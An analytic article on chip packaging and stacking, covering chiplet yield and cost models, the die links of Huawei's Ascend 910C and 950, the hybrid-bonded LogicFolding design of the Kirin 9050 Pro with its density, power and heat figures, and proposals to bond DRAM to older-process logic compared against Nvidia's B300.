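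Published models differ on how many dies a processor should be split into. *Chiplet Actuary* concludes that two or three are usually enough, and that going from three to five at 5 nm saves less than 10% more in defect costs. Graening and colleagues found the lowest cost for an 800 mm² processor at nine dies on a 3 nm process and four on a 40 nm process. They assumed 0.5 defects per cm², while *Chiplet Actuary* used 0.13 when it checked its results against AMD's 7 nm processors. They also tested no design with fewer than four dies, so the true optimum at 40 nm might be lower. In *Chiplet-Gym* (2024), packaging a 60-chiplet AI processor costs 1.62 times as much as packaging a single die, but the savings on silicon exceed the added packaging cost.

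Graening and colleagues also account for unused exposure area, which matters when scanners are scarce. The 858 mm² exposure field holds two dies of up to 429 mm² but only one of the 4.4 cm² (440 mm²) halves in the table, so almost half of every exposure would be unused. If lithography makes up 30% of the wafer's cost, this raises the cost of the silicon by 28% under their formula. The designer would do better to trim each half slightly so that two fit.

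### What crossing between dies costs

Data moves more slowly between dies than within one. Hu, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *StrataCL*, a paper with several Huawei co-authors, measured this on the Ascend 910C:

| Access from one 910C die | Delay | Bandwidth in one direction |
|---|---|---|
| Other die in the same package | 0.2 µs | 210 GB/s |
| Another package in the same server | 0.7 µs | 170 GB/s |
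| A package in another server | 2.1 µs | 150 GB/s |

Each die can read its own memory at up to 1,600 GB/s, nearly eight times the measured rate between dies. The delay between dies is 0.2 µs, or 400 clock cycles at 2 GHz. That is a tenth of the delay between servers, but the bandwidth is only 40% higher. The gain is small because Huawei's server network is fast and the link inside the package is slow.

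Hu and colleagues say the link carries at most 540 GB/s in both directions combined. Nvidia says the link between the two dies of its Blackwell processors carries 10 TB/s, about 18 times as much. BestHub's *Inside Huawei’s Ascend 910C AI Chip*, a reposted analysis and so a weak source, gives a ratio of 10 to 20.

Programmers have to work around a narrow link between dies. *IndexServe* (2026) treats each 910C die as a separate processor, so it counts 768 processors in a system of 384 packages. Zuo, Lin and colleagues (2025) also divide work by die in *Serving Large Language Models on Huawei CloudMatrix384*, Huawei's description of that system. They ran a model made of many specialised subnetworks, called experts, with exactly one on each die.

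Links also use energy. At one picojoule per bit, a link draws 8 W for each terabyte per second it carries, so a 10 TB/s link would draw 80 W and the 910C's link about 4 W at full speed. Longer and coarser connections generally need more energy per bit, which is another reason to pay for an interposer or a bridge. He estimates that moving data takes over 80% of the energy in a large AI cluster, though that includes traffic between packages and racks.

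### Huawei's Ascend 910C and 950

The 910C has two identical compute dies of about 665 mm² each and eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), each a pile of memory dies. Each compute die has 24 cores for matrix arithmetic and 48 for other operations.

The best available account of how Huawei joined the dies comes from the analyst Lennart Heim, who, according to Wccftech, expected each die to have its own silicon interposer, with an organic substrate connecting the two. A single interposer under both dies would have to cover more than 1,330 mm² even without the memory, so two smaller ones are easier to make. The substrate's coarse wiring would also explain the slow link between the dies. Many of the 910C's compute dies came from TSMC, so the chip is better evidence of Huawei's packaging choices than of SMIC's manufacturing. A teardown reported by Notebookcheck found that the memory was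 foreign too, with parts from Samsung and SK Hynix.

The 950 depends much more on SMIC. Epoch AI, relying partly on a purported photograph, describes two compute dies of about 400 mm² each and what appear to be separate I/O dies. In the keynote *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, Xu (2025), one of Huawei's chairmen, said that Huawei would package the same 950 die with two kinds of memory. The 950PR has cheaper, slower memory and handles the first stage of answering a prompt, which depends more on arithmetic than on memory bandwidth. The 950DT has faster memory for generating the answer and for training. According to He's paper, the Ascend line relies on chiplets and "2.5D fan-out", the side-by-side arrangement, but the paper doesn't specify how Huawei joins the 950's dies.

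| | Ascend 910C | Ascend 950PR | Ascend 950DT | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute dies | 2 × 665 mm² | 2 × 400 mm² | 2 × 400 mm² | 2, each near the 858 mm² limit |
| Memory bandwidth | 3.2 TB/s | 1.6 TB/s | 4 TB/s | 8 TB/s |
| Peak 8-bit arithmetic | about 1.5 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | 1 PFLOPS | not compared |
| Peak 4-bit arithmetic | not supported | 2 PFLOPS | 2 PFLOPS | 13.5 PFLOPS |

(One PFLOPS is a quadrillion operations per second. The 910C's 8-bit figure follows from the throughput and efficiency that Zuo and colleagues report, and uses whole numbers, while the 950's uses floating-point numbers.)

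Products can fall short of these design figures. The Atlas 350 card, built on the 950PR, has a memory bandwidth of 1.4 TB/s and draws 600 W, according to TrendForce.

Between the two generations, Huawei cut the compute silicon in each package by 40%, and peak 8-bit performance fell by about a third. Huawei probably made the cut to raise yield, and yield calculations support this explanation. A wafer of 400 mm² dies gives about 1.6 times as much working silicon as a wafer of 665 mm² dies at 0.14 defects per cm², and twice as much at 0.24. Two 400 mm² dies can also share one exposure if their dimensions fit the exposure field, while a 665 mm² die needs its own.

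Huawei remains far behind Nvidia's current chips. At 4-bit arithmetic, the B300 is 6.75 times as fast as the 950. At 8-bit arithmetic, the 950 is only about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. Epoch AI expects the gap to widen to about 17.5 times in 2027 as Nvidia moves to its Rubin generation. Xu had said the 960 would arrive in the fourth quarter of 2027 with twice the 950's computing power, but Huawei has since brought part of that generation forward. The 960DT is now due in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026).

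### What splitting cannot change

More or larger dies can close only part of the gap with the B300. Nvidia's two dies have roughly twice the area of Huawei's and use a relative of TSMC's N5 process, which is about 1.2 times as dense as SMIC's N+3. Area and density together account for a factor of about 2.6. Another factor of 2.6 remains, and Epoch AI attributes such differences to clock speed, power and the design of the arithmetic units, among other things.

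Huawei's roadmap depends heavily on adding silicon. Huawei plans for the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to have four times the 950's peak performance. SMIC's next process, N+4, would increase transistor density by only about 20%, so the remaining factor of 3.3 would have to come from other changes. If it all came from a larger silicon area, each package would need about 2,700 mm² of compute silicon, or nearly seven dies the size of the 950's. Faster clocks or better circuits would reduce that area.

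Splitting a processor into chiplets doesn't make its transistors faster or more efficient. Two half-size dies use as much energy per calculation as one large die, plus the energy for the links between them. This is a serious limitation for SMIC, because SemiAnalysis found that it is even further behind in efficiency than in density. A package with more dies also produces more heat in a small space, and Ahmad, DC and colleagues report that packages drawing several kilowatts already overwhelm conventional cooling.

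Huawei can instead connect more packages. According to SemiAnalysis, each 910C has only a third of a Blackwell's performance, but Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 system connects 384 of them to deliver 300 PFLOPS of 16-bit arithmetic, almost double Nvidia's 72-processor GB200 system. It takes up 16 racks, compared with one for Nvidia's system.

Side-by-side packaging also has a geometric limit, which He calls the fan-out dilemma. Computing power grows with the area of the silicon, but memory, network and power connections have to enter around its edge. Two 20 by 20 mm dies placed next to each other have an outer edge of 120 mm. Four in a square have twice the computing power but only a third more outer edge, 160 mm. He expects the Ascend line to stay with side-by-side logic until about 2030, when Huawei plans to introduce stacked logic in the Ascend 990.

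## Stacking logic on logic with hybrid bonding

Huawei first used stacked logic in a phone processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, which it launched on 7 September 2026. The chip, called the Kirin 2026 in Huawei's research papers, consists of two dies bonded face to face. TechNode's *Huawei unveils Kirin 9050 Pro chip* (2026) reports Huawei's claim that the design raises transistor density without finer manufacturing. Stacking packs heat into less space, so it is easier to try in a phone processor, which draws a few watts, than in an AI processor, which draws hundreds.

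### From two wafers to one stack

Hybrid bonding joins chips through copper pads and the oxide around them, without solder. The factory starts with two finished wafers, each with its own transistors and wiring.

1. It polishes both wafers until the oxide is almost perfectly flat and the copper pads sit a few nanometres below the surface. A single particle left behind can hold the surfaces apart and disconnect the pads around it.
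2. A bonding machine turns one wafer upside down and aligns it with the other. Huawei's pads are 1.5 µm apart, and He gives an alignment error below 0.5 µm as the requirement. If each pad is 0.75 µm wide, an error of 0.5 µm leaves only a third of that width in contact.
3. The machine presses the wafers together, and the oxide surfaces stick. Heat then makes the copper expand more than the oxide, so the pads meet and fuse.
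4. The factory grinds away most of the silicon from the back of one wafer. Wang, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *ETLA-3D*, model a stack in which the thinned die keeps 10 µm of silicon and the other die has 200 µm.
5. Through-silicon vias, vertical wires that pass through the thinned die, connect the stack to the package. Without them the chip would have no power, because the wiring of both dies faces inwards.
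6. The factory tests the stacks, cuts the bonded wafers apart and packages the stacks that pass.

In the model by Wang and colleagues, each die has 10 µm of wiring layers and the bond is 0.4 µm thick, so a signal travels about 20 µm from one die's transistors to the other's. On a flat chip, it may have to travel hundreds of micrometres sideways, according to the news agency 财联社's *韬定律，细节再公开* (2026).

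A factory could also build a second layer of transistors directly on top of the first. This would allow even finer connections, but the heat needed to make the upper transistors can damage the lower ones. Huawei therefore chose to bond finished wafers, according to the newspaper 经济观察报's *华为更新韬定律论文，首次详细公开逻辑折叠工艺参数* (2026).

### The yield of an untested pair

Wafer-to-wafer bonding joins every die to whichever die lies opposite. The factory can test both wafers beforehand and know which dies are bad, but it can't remove them. A stack works only if both dies and the connections between them work:

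stack yield = upper die yield × lower die yield × bonding yield

The Kirin 9050 Pro's dies are about 1.2 cm² each. The table calculates yields with a Poisson model and assumes perfect bonding. The repair column assumes that cache fills 60% of the lower die and that spare rows and columns of memory cells repair 90% of the cache's defects.

| Defects per cm² | One 1.2 cm² die | Stack, no repair | Stack, with cache repair | Flat 1.4 cm² phone chip |
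|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 89% | 79% | 84% | 87% |
| 0.25 | 74% | 55% | 64% | 70% |
| 0.5 | 55% | 30% | 41% | 50% |

Without repair, stacking untested dies yields no better than making one large die, just as with untested chiplets. At 0.25 defects per cm², bonding two whole wafers of 525 dies each gives about 287 working stacks. If the factory could instead cut up the wafers, test the dies and bond only the good ones, it would get about 388, so bonding whole wafers wastes about 100 good dies from each.

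The vertical connections need repair even more than the dies do. He gives a failure rate below 100 per million for through-silicon vias and a repair rate of 99.9%. A teardown found about 80,000 of these vias, so an average chip could have up to eight bad ones. With eight failures on average, only exp(−8) = 0.03% of chips would work if a chip needed every via. Repairing 99.9% of the failures reduces the average to 0.008 per chip and raises the yield to 99.2%. Many vias carry power in parallel, so a single failure is often harmless.

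He also reports a yield of about 100% "with smart redundancy". This figure appears among the bonding requirements and probably covers only the connections, since redundant vias can't repair a defective transistor. He said the whole chip's yield was already slightly better than its predecessor's, according to Caixin's *Huawei’s Bid to Rewrite the Rules of Chip Scaling* (2026). At the same defect density, repair or an older, cleaner process would have to eliminate about 84% of the lower die's fatal defects to achieve that yield. Alternatively, SMIC could have cut its defect density by about 42%. Either is possible, but a combination is more likely.

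Huawei sells the chip only in its most expensive phones, possibly because few stacks work, though it may also want to set those models apart. 凤凰网科技's *华为详解麒麟9050系列* (2026) reports that Yu Chengdong, the head of Huawei's device business, promised folded chips in more models. A move into cheaper, high-volume phones would be better evidence of a good yield than any statement so far.

### How folding shortens the wires

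Huawei's method, which He calls LogicFolding, spreads one circuit over two or more bonded dies. Her paper presents it as part of "tau scaling", named after the Greek letter engineers use for a time constant. She argues that smaller transistors were useful mainly because they saved time, so engineers should look for any change that reduces delay.

A processor works in steps timed by a clock. In each step, signals leave one group of flip-flops, pass through logic gates and have to reach the next group before the following tick. The slowest route, called the critical path, limits the clock speed. Part of its delay comes from the gates and part from the wires between them. For a plain wire with resistance r and capacitance c per unit of length, the delay is roughly:

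delay = ½ × r × c × length²

A wire that is 20% shorter has 36% less delay, and one that is 70% shorter has 91% less. Designers usually break up long wires with amplifying circuits called buffers, which make the delay grow in proportion to length. Shortening a wire then saves less time, but the wire also needs fewer buffers.

If a square circuit is split evenly over two layers, each layer has half the area and its sides are 1/√2 as long, or 29% shorter, so the wires should be roughly that much shorter too. He's May 2026 paper reports about 30% less wire on a representative core. Her September paper reports reductions of 20% for typical core wiring and up to 70% for some critical connections.

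Every vertical link adds resistance and capacitance, and each through-silicon via displaces some standard cells. Folding a path makes sense only if the wiring it removes causes more delay than the links it adds. He writes that critical paths in phone chips and memory already meet this condition, but that it depends on the workload.

The two layers also come from different wafers, whose transistors never match exactly, so it is harder to deliver the clock signal to both layers at the same moment. Huawei adjusts the clock timing after manufacture, which He says added more than 5% to performance by itself. If the 13% rise in clock speed includes that gain, shorter wires account for only part of the rise.

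### Why the bonding pitch matters

If vertical links are far apart, a signal has to run sideways to reach one and then sideways again on the other die. He therefore recommends a bonding pitch less than three times that of the top metal layer, and ideally equal to it. At a ratio below three, designers can split circuits between the dies in small pieces instead of whole functional blocks. At a ratio near one, the second die behaves almost like another set of metal layers.

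Huawei's top metal has a pitch of 720 nm, so the limit is three times that, or 2.16 µm. The 1.5 µm bonding pitch is within the limit, at 2.1 times the metal pitch. SemiAnalysis measured much coarser pitches of 1,920 and 4,600 nm in the top two metal layers of the Kirin 9030, so the folded chip must have different upper wiring.

TrendForce's *Huawei Addresses Tau Scaling Heat Concerns* (2026) gives the pitches and link counts for this chip and its planned successors. They can be checked against the die area from the teardown:

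| | Bonding pitch | Ratio to 720 nm | Links that fit on 120.65 mm² | Huawei's count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kirin 2026 | 1.5 µm | 2.1 | 54 million | about 50 million |
| Kirin 2027 test chips | 1 µm | 1.4 | 121 million | over 100 million |
| Plan for the next three years | 0.72 µm | 1.0 | 233 million | over 200 million |

The numbers match closely, which supports the 1.5 µm claim, though Huawei may have calculated its count from the pitch in the same way. Only 10 to 15% of the links carry signals. Most of the rest help distribute power between the layers.

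### What Huawei measured

Huawei compared the Kirin 2026 with the flat Kirin 9030 Pro, which it says uses the same process node. According to He, transistor density rose from 155 to 238 million per mm², the top clock speed rose by 13% to 3.1 GHz, and the performance core became 41% more efficient. The clock speed of the fast on-chip memory (SRAM) rose by more than 40%. All these measurements are Huawei's own. The density gain is 53.5%, which the paper rounds up to 55%, though Huawei's later publicity gives the correct figure.

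The 41% figure changed meaning between versions of the paper. In May it was a gain in power efficiency, which would mean 29% less power for the same work. In the July abstract it was a 41% reduction in power at equal performance, which would mean 69% more work per watt. The July wording fits the published test, in which the core used 0.59 times the power of its predecessor.

Lower voltage explains most of the saving. The power a circuit uses for switching is proportional to its capacitance, its clock frequency and the square of its voltage. Huawei lowered the core's voltage from 1.1 to 0.9 V, which by itself reduces this power by 33%. According to 李's account of the September paper, *华为何庭波更新韬定律论文*, the clock also ran 9% slower in the equal-performance test. Together, the two changes would reduce power to 0.67 × 0.91 = 0.61 of its original level, close to the measured 0.59. Folding helps indirectly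 by shortening the circuit's paths, which lets it meet its timing at a lower voltage.

But a core that does the same work at a 9% slower clock must do about 10% more per cycle. Improvements to the core or its caches probably contributed, so folding can't account for the full 41%.

### How much logic Huawei has folded

Kurnal Insights, a chip analysis group, published photographs of both Kirin 9050 Pro dies on 30 September 2026. Each die measures 11.13 by 10.84 mm, or 120.65 mm², according to IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026), which describes one as the logic die and the other as memory and cache. *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei’s LogicFolding chip architecture, report says* (Downing, 2026) also describes the lower die as mostly cache and input/output circuits.

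This makes the chip look much like AMD's V-Cache processors, which have extra cache on a separate bonded die, but every major block of the Huawei chip spans both dies. Bùi reports this in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, after the review channel Geekerwan had a laboratory cut the chip open. In the fastest CPU core, most of the execution units are on the upper die, and the first- and second-level caches are on the lower die, directly beneath the circuits that load and store data.

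A core uses its first-level cache constantly and needs data from it within a few clock cycles, so putting that cache on another die is much more demanding than adding a large, slower cache. Huawei's own account matches the teardown. At an October briefing, product manager Xu Songyu described the route between a CPU core and its first two caches as a typical critical path that Huawei had folded, according to 雷峰网's *首款韬定律逻辑折叠芯片量产，麒麟9050让华为旗舰手机玩出什么新花样？*.

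He's paper describes a more ambitious design that splits the gates of a single critical path between both dies. There is less evidence that the Kirin 9050 Pro does this. Huawei's density figure and 68% area utilisation imply about 20 billion transistors, and the company counts just over five million signal links. That is roughly one link for every 4,000 transistors, so nearly all connections between gates must stay within one die. He herself calls this first version conservative and says that Huawei folded only selected critical paths.

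The teardowns therefore support describing the chip as logic stacked on its own caches, with perhaps some logic stacked on logic. Die photographs can't settle whether any logic is stacked on logic. Memory is easy to recognise in them because its cells form regular arrays, but an analyst would have to remove and photograph the wiring layer by layer to trace a path from gate to gate.

One teardown figure doesn't fit He's paper. Bùi reports that clearance around the 80,000 vias uses about 8% of the lower die's usable area, which would be up to 120 µm² per via. The via pitch in He's paper is below 6 µm, or at most 36 µm² per via. Either the vias need far more clearance than that pitch implies, or one of the teardown's estimates is wrong.

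### Which process made each die

Several reports say that SMIC made the upper die on N+3 and the lower one on the older N+2. IT之家 attributes this to an X user's interpretation of the die photographs. Bùi gives the same processes in his account of Geekerwan's teardown, but notes that neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed them. Measuring the gate pitch of both dies in cross-section could check the claim, since N+3 has the tighter pitch.

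Whether the lower die is N+2 or N+3 affects both the technical claim and the cost. If it is N+2, Huawei's statement that the new chip uses the same node as its predecessor is true only of the upper die. But each phone chip would then need only one 120.65 mm² die from N+3, SMIC's hardest process, compared with one of about 140 mm² for the Kirin 9030. An N+3 wafer would therefore supply about 17% more phone chips before yield losses. If both dies are N+3, two wafers would produce 525 stacks, compared with about 900 flat chips.

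### More transistors per footprint, fewer per wafer

Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per mm² is a footprint density, meaning the transistors in both layers divided by the area of one layer. The density over the total silicon area is 119 million per mm², 23% below the flat chip's 155 million.

| | Kirin 9030 Pro | Kirin 9050 Pro | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Footprint | about 140 mm² | 120.65 mm² | −14% |
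| Total silicon | about 140 mm² | 241.3 mm² | +72% |
| Density per footprint | 155 million/mm² | 238 million/mm² | +54% |
| Density per area of silicon | 155 million/mm² | 119 million/mm² | −23% |
| Silicon per million transistors | 0.0065 mm² | 0.0084 mm² | +30% |

(Densities use Huawei's formula.)

Folding therefore saves space inside a phone and shortens wires, but it uses 30% more silicon per transistor, whereas a finer process would have used less. This difference is large for a chipmaker that is short of scanner time, and footprint density doesn't measure how many chips a factory can supply.

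The weighted industry formula gives a lower footprint density, 175 million transistors per mm², according to Wu Zihao, a semiconductor consultant quoted by Caixin. That figure still counts two layers of transistors, while the figures for Intel's 18A and TSMC's processes count only one.

Ahmad and Wagner apply the same method to AMD's MI450X, an AI processor that stacks a die made on TSMC's 2 nm process on top of one made on its 3 nm process. Adding the two layers gives a theoretical 460 million transistors per mm² in 2026. On the same basis, Huawei's target for 2031 is 295 million. Stacking can't close the density gap as long as companies with EUV can stack their chips too.

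Critics also dispute how new the idea is. Nvidia and TSMC point out that the industry has stacked chips for about a decade, according to Caixin's *Huawei's Chip Design Vision Faces Reality Check* (2026). Hutcheson also finds little new in it in *Huawei’s Strategic Assault on Moore’s Law* (2026). Ahmad and Wagner, however, see a difference from AMD's existing products, which put caches and connections on separate dies but don't divide a single logic block. Downing covers a Bloomberg report that Qualcomm will license the patents behind LogicFolding. If correct, the report suggests that at least one large chip designer sees some value in them.

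### Whether the stack overheats

Heat is the usual objection to stacking logic. Wang and colleagues assume in their model that only 5% of the heat leaves through the package underneath, so nearly all the heat from the lower die must pass through the upper one. On the way it crosses the wiring layers of both dies, which are mostly insulating material.

The temperature difference across those layers is the heat flow per unit of area times their thickness, divided by their thermal conductivity. Suppose the wiring is 20 µm thick in total and conducts 2 watts per metre-kelvin, an illustrative value. A cache that produces 0.1 W per mm² would then be 1 °C hotter than the layer above. A busy execution unit at 1 W per mm² would be 10 °C hotter, in addition to the warming it causes in the circuits above it. Burying cache is therefore much safer than burying execution units, and the Kirin 9050 Pro's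 layout buries cache.

In September 2026 He (2026), in *Huawei's τ Chip Was Supposed to Melt?*, replied that moving signals uses more energy than computing with them, so a chip with shorter wires produces less heat in the first place. 李 and 经济观察报 report these results at equal performance:

| Block | Power | Power per footprint area |
|---|---|---|
| Neural processor (NPU) | −66% | −73% |
| Graphics processor (GPU) | −58% | not given |
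| CPU performance core | −41% | −6% |
| Signal processor (DSP) | −25% | +24% |
| DSP redesigned for the Kirin 2027 | −47% | below the flat version |

The DSP shows that the objection is sound. Its power fell by a quarter, but its footprint shrank by 40%, so its heat became more concentrated. Power density barely improved in the CPU core, where a phone's worst hot spots often occur.

The NPU's power saving comes mostly from extra hardware. It did the same 29 trillion operations per second with its clock slowed by 63%, so it must have done 2.7 times as much work per cycle. Its voltage fell from 0.85 to 0.55 V. A flat NPU with 2.7 times the hardware, at the same lower clock and voltage, would use about 42% of the original power, a saving of 58%. The folded NPU saved 66%, so shorter wires and other changes may explain only the remaining eight percentage points. This estimate ignores leakage,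 the current that flows even when transistors don't switch.

Other details fit this explanation. Tian Feng, a technology analyst interviewed in 上海证券报's *华为何庭波再发韬定律论文，大咖系统解读* (2026), says that Huawei replaced one large and two small NPU cores with four large ones. The published changes in power and power density also imply that the NPU's footprint grew by about 26%, so its two layers together contain about 2.5 times as much silicon as before. Stacking made room for the extra cores, but a larger single-layer chip could also have held them.

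Huawei also manages heat through layout. 快科技's *3D堆叠不会烧！华为韬定律用实测数据反驳3D堆叠发热论* (2026) reports that its engineers avoided folding the circuits that use the most power and put the hottest blocks where heat escapes most easily. They also offset hot blocks so none sits directly above another. These precautions keep the chip cool but limit how much of it Huawei can fold.

The paper by He acknowledges that tau scaling is a law about time, not energy. Power can rise if designers use all the saved time to raise clock speeds. Cailian Press (财联社) adds that getting heat out of the lower layer is still a problem. Intel's Lakefield, an earlier stacked processor, failed because of heat and yield problems, according to Caixin.

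Power measured at equal performance doesn't show how a phone behaves at full load. Bùi calls Geekerwan's results impressive, which is encouraging but doesn't establish whether the stack traps heat. A better test is to run a heavy game or benchmark for half an hour in a warm room and record clock speed, power and surface temperature. If the stack traps heat, the chip will start fast and slow down sharply within minutes. The flat Kirin 9030 is a useful baseline because some of its cores already failed to hold their rated clock speeds.

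### The roadmap to 2031

KOCPC's *Huawei’s latest 2026 Kirin paper claims a process node of only 1.5μm* (2026) lists Huawei's targets year by year. The weighted densities are Huawei's figures divided by 1.36 to match the usual industry formula, and they still count all layers together.

| Year | Huawei's density, million/mm² | Weighted density, million/mm² | Top clock speed | Status in late 2026 |
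|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 155 | 114 | 2.75 GHz | On sale, flat chip |
| 2026 | 238 | 175 | 3.1 GHz | On sale |
| 2027 | 252 | 186 | 3.39 GHz | Test chips exist |
| 2028 | 266 | 196 | 3.71 GHz | Design and simulation |
| 2029 | 277 | 204 | 4.0 GHz | Design and simulation |
| 2030 | 292 | 215 | 4.3 GHz | Target |
| 2031 | over 400 | over 295 | 5.0 GHz | Target |

Only the 2026 and 2027 figures are based on chips that have been made. Xu Songyu said in October that Huawei already had the Kirin 2027 and that every test so far had met expectations. Ahmad and Wagner note that the power these chips use at 3.1 and 3.39 GHz is unknown, which matters more at higher clock speeds. If voltage had to increase in proportion to frequency, a core at 5 GHz would use (5 / 3.1)³ = 4.2 times as much power as the same core at 3.1 GHz.

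After the jump in 2026, the density targets rise by only about 5% a year up to 2030. By Huawei's formula, two full layers of N+3 would reach 308 million transistors per mm², so SMIC could meet even the 2030 target without a finer process. If the lower die is N+2, however, the maximum is only 280 million, and Huawei would have to move that die to a better process by 2030.

Ahmad and Wagner suggest that reaching the 2031 target, which Huawei describes as equivalent to a 1.4 nm process, would require a third active layer, partial use of EUV or a much denser flat process. Two layers of their hypothetical N+4 would reach about 374 million, which is too low. Two layers of N+5 would reach 444 million, and three of N+3 would reach 462 million.

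A third layer would have to attach to the back of another die and connect through its silicon, because only two dies can be bonded face to face. Through-silicon vias 6 µm apart would provide only a sixteenth as many links per unit of area as bonds 1.5 µm apart. Yield would fall further. At 0.25 defects per cm², 40% of stacks with three unrepaired layers of the present size would work, compared with 55% of those with two.

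Design software is another constraint. He considers new tools the most important investment for the next decade, because existing programs can't place and time a circuit across several dies as a single design. She expects Huawei to eventually fold whole chips over three, four or more layers.

Huawei has also applied LogicFolding to the Kunpeng 950, a server processor, with a projected density gain of 33%, according to Caixin. The Ascend AI processors are a harder case because their dies are larger. At 0.14 defects per cm², a 400 mm² die yields 57%, but a stack of two dies bonded without testing yields only 33%. Placing two tested dies side by side instead would give about 75% more working processors from the same wafers. Unless SMIC greatly reduces its defect density or the designs can tolerate many defects, folding Ascend dies wafer to wafer would reduce the number of AI processors Huawei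 can make.

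## Stacking memory on logic made with an older process

Hybrid bonding can also connect memory to a processor across the whole face of the die instead of around its edge, which avoids the fan-out dilemma that He describes for side-by-side packages. In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, a professor at Tsinghua University and a senior figure in China's semiconductor industry association, argued that such stacking would let 14 nm logic rival Nvidia's 4 nm processors. Whether that is possible depends on how much of its time a processor spends waiting for data.

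### When a processor waits for data

A processor can't work faster than its arithmetic units can calculate, or faster than its memory can supply the numbers. Engineers call this the roofline rule, after the shape of its graph:

speed = the lesser of peak compute and (memory bandwidth × operations per byte)

Operations per byte is the number of calculations a processor does for each byte it moves to or from memory. Huawei's Ascend 950DT peaks at 1,000 TFLOPS (trillion operations per second) in 8-bit arithmetic and has a memory bandwidth of 4 TB/s. Its break-even point is therefore 1,000 / 4 = 250 operations per byte. Below that, memory bandwidth limits the chip's speed.

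Generating text falls far below it. Suppose a language model has 70 billion weights (the numbers it learned in training) and each takes up one byte. To produce one token (a word or part of a word), the processor reads all 70 GB and does one multiplication and one addition with each weight. That is 2 operations per byte, so the rule gives 4 × 2 = 8 TFLOPS, less than 1% of the peak. Even with faster arithmetic, the 950DT could generate at most 4,000 / 70 = 57 tokens per second.

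Serving many users at once helps, because the processor reads each weight once and uses it for all of them. But each conversation has its own cache of intermediate results, which other users can't share. With 64 users and 1 GB of cache each, every step reads 134 GB and does 9 trillion operations, or 67 operations per byte. Speed rises to about 270 TFLOPS, which is still only about a quarter of the peak, and the 950DT's 144 GB of memory is nearly full.

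Training works on thousands of tokens at a time. A typical step multiplies a batch of 8,192 tokens, each represented by 8,192 numbers, by a grid of 8,192 × 8,192 weights, which takes 2 × 8,192³ = 1.1 trillion operations. At one byte per number, the inputs, weights and results total 3 × 8,192² bytes, or 201 MB, so the processor does about 5,460 operations per byte. At that ratio, the memory could supply data fast enough for 21,800 TFLOPS, so the processor's 1,000 TFLOPS limits the speed. Other parts of training, such as updating the weights, do much less arithmetic per byte.

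Reading a prompt resembles training, because the processor handles many tokens together, so the 950PR can do that job with slower memory.

### Devices that bond DRAM to logic

Dynamic random-access memory (DRAM) is the ordinary working memory of computers. TechInsights' *China breaks through restrictions with advanced chiplet strategy* (2023) describes the Jasminer X4, a Chinese chip for mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum, as the industry's first to bond DRAM directly to logic. Each attempt at Ethereum's mining puzzle required reading about 8 KB from random places in a data set of several gigabytes but little arithmetic, so memory bandwidth determined mining speed. The logic die measures 32 by 21 mm and is made with an old 40/45 nm process at the Wuhan chipmaker XMC, according to Or-Bach, who heads the 3D-chip company MonolithIC 3D. Ethereum ended mining in September 2022, which removed most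 of the chip's market.

In 2022, Alibaba presented a research prototype with 25 nm DRAM stacked on 55 nm logic. It runs recommendation systems, which look up many small records and do little with each. The prototype has a bandwidth of 1.38 TB/s and answers 184 queries per second per watt. Or-Bach quotes Xu Dawen, founder of the Chinese firm Seehi, as saying that it is nine times as fast as a CPU and over 300 times as energy-efficient. A CPU is easy to beat at this kind of work, so these ratios are a poor guide to how the prototype would compare with an Nvidia processor. Xu also forecast that Seehi's SH9000, then still a design, would do twice the useful work of Nvidia's A100, a processor from 2020.

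*A Full-Stack Performance Evaluation Infrastructure for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Accelerators* (2026) gives typical figures for the connection between DRAM and logic. Pads 3 µm apart provide 110,000 links per mm², and reading a bit takes 0.66 to 0.88 picojoules, 77 to 83% less than with HBM. The pads are twice as far apart as in Huawei's Kirin 9050 Pro, so bonding DRAM is less demanding than folding logic.

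Capacity is a bigger problem. The Alibaba prototype stores 64 megabits per mm², so one layer on the largest die a scanner can print (858 mm²) would hold only 6.9 GB, a tenth of the 70 GB model above. According to the researchers' industry partners, cited in *Hardware-Software Co-design for 3D-DRAM-based LLM Serving Accelerator* (2026), the current mature process can stack four layers of DRAM on logic for 80 GB or more. Fitting 80 GB into four layers of 858 mm² would require 186 megabits per mm², about three times the density of Alibaba's prototype. The Japanese firm SAIMEMORY has stacked eight DRAM layers on one logic die, each with silicon only about 3 µm thick, according to the VLSI Symposium (2026). Its prototype has a memory array of only 1.125 GB, so it is better evidence for the stacking method than for the capacity of a product.

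Heat also limits these designs. DRAM loses its charge faster as it warms up and has to be refreshed more often, so it works poorly next to logic that draws hundreds of watts. Several of the recent designs reviewed in *DeepStack* (2026) take temperature into account for this reason.

### Testing Wei Shaojun's claim

Wei proposed bonding 14 nm logic to 18 nm DRAM, both made in China. The chip would be "software-defined", meaning software could rearrange its circuits to suit each task. According to Tom's Hardware's *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs*, he put its performance at 120 TFLOPS for about 60 W, or 2 TFLOPS per watt, and did not specify a number format. The format matters because processors do far more operations per second on shorter numbers. Nvidia's B300, for example, is six times as fast at 4-bit as at 16-bit arithmetic.

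| | Wei's proposal | Nvidia B300 |
|---|---|---|
| Logic process | 14 nm | 4 nm-class |
| Peak compute | 120 TFLOPS, format not given | 13,500 TFLOPS (4-bit), 4,500 (8-bit), 2,250 (16-bit) |
| Power | about 60 W | about 1,260 W |
| TFLOPS per watt | 2 | 10.7 (4-bit), 3.6 (8-bit), 1.8 (16-bit) |
| Memory capacity | not given | 288 GB |
| Memory bandwidth | not given | 8 TB/s |

(The B300's power follows from its 4-bit speed and the efficiency that Tom's Hardware gives.)

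One B300 has the peak compute of 19 of Wei's chips if his figure is for 16-bit arithmetic, or 113 if it is for 4-bit. The two chips are closer in compute per watt. Tom's Hardware says the B300 is five times as efficient, but it uses Nvidia's 4-bit figure. If Wei meant 16-bit arithmetic, his chip would be slightly more efficient than the B300.

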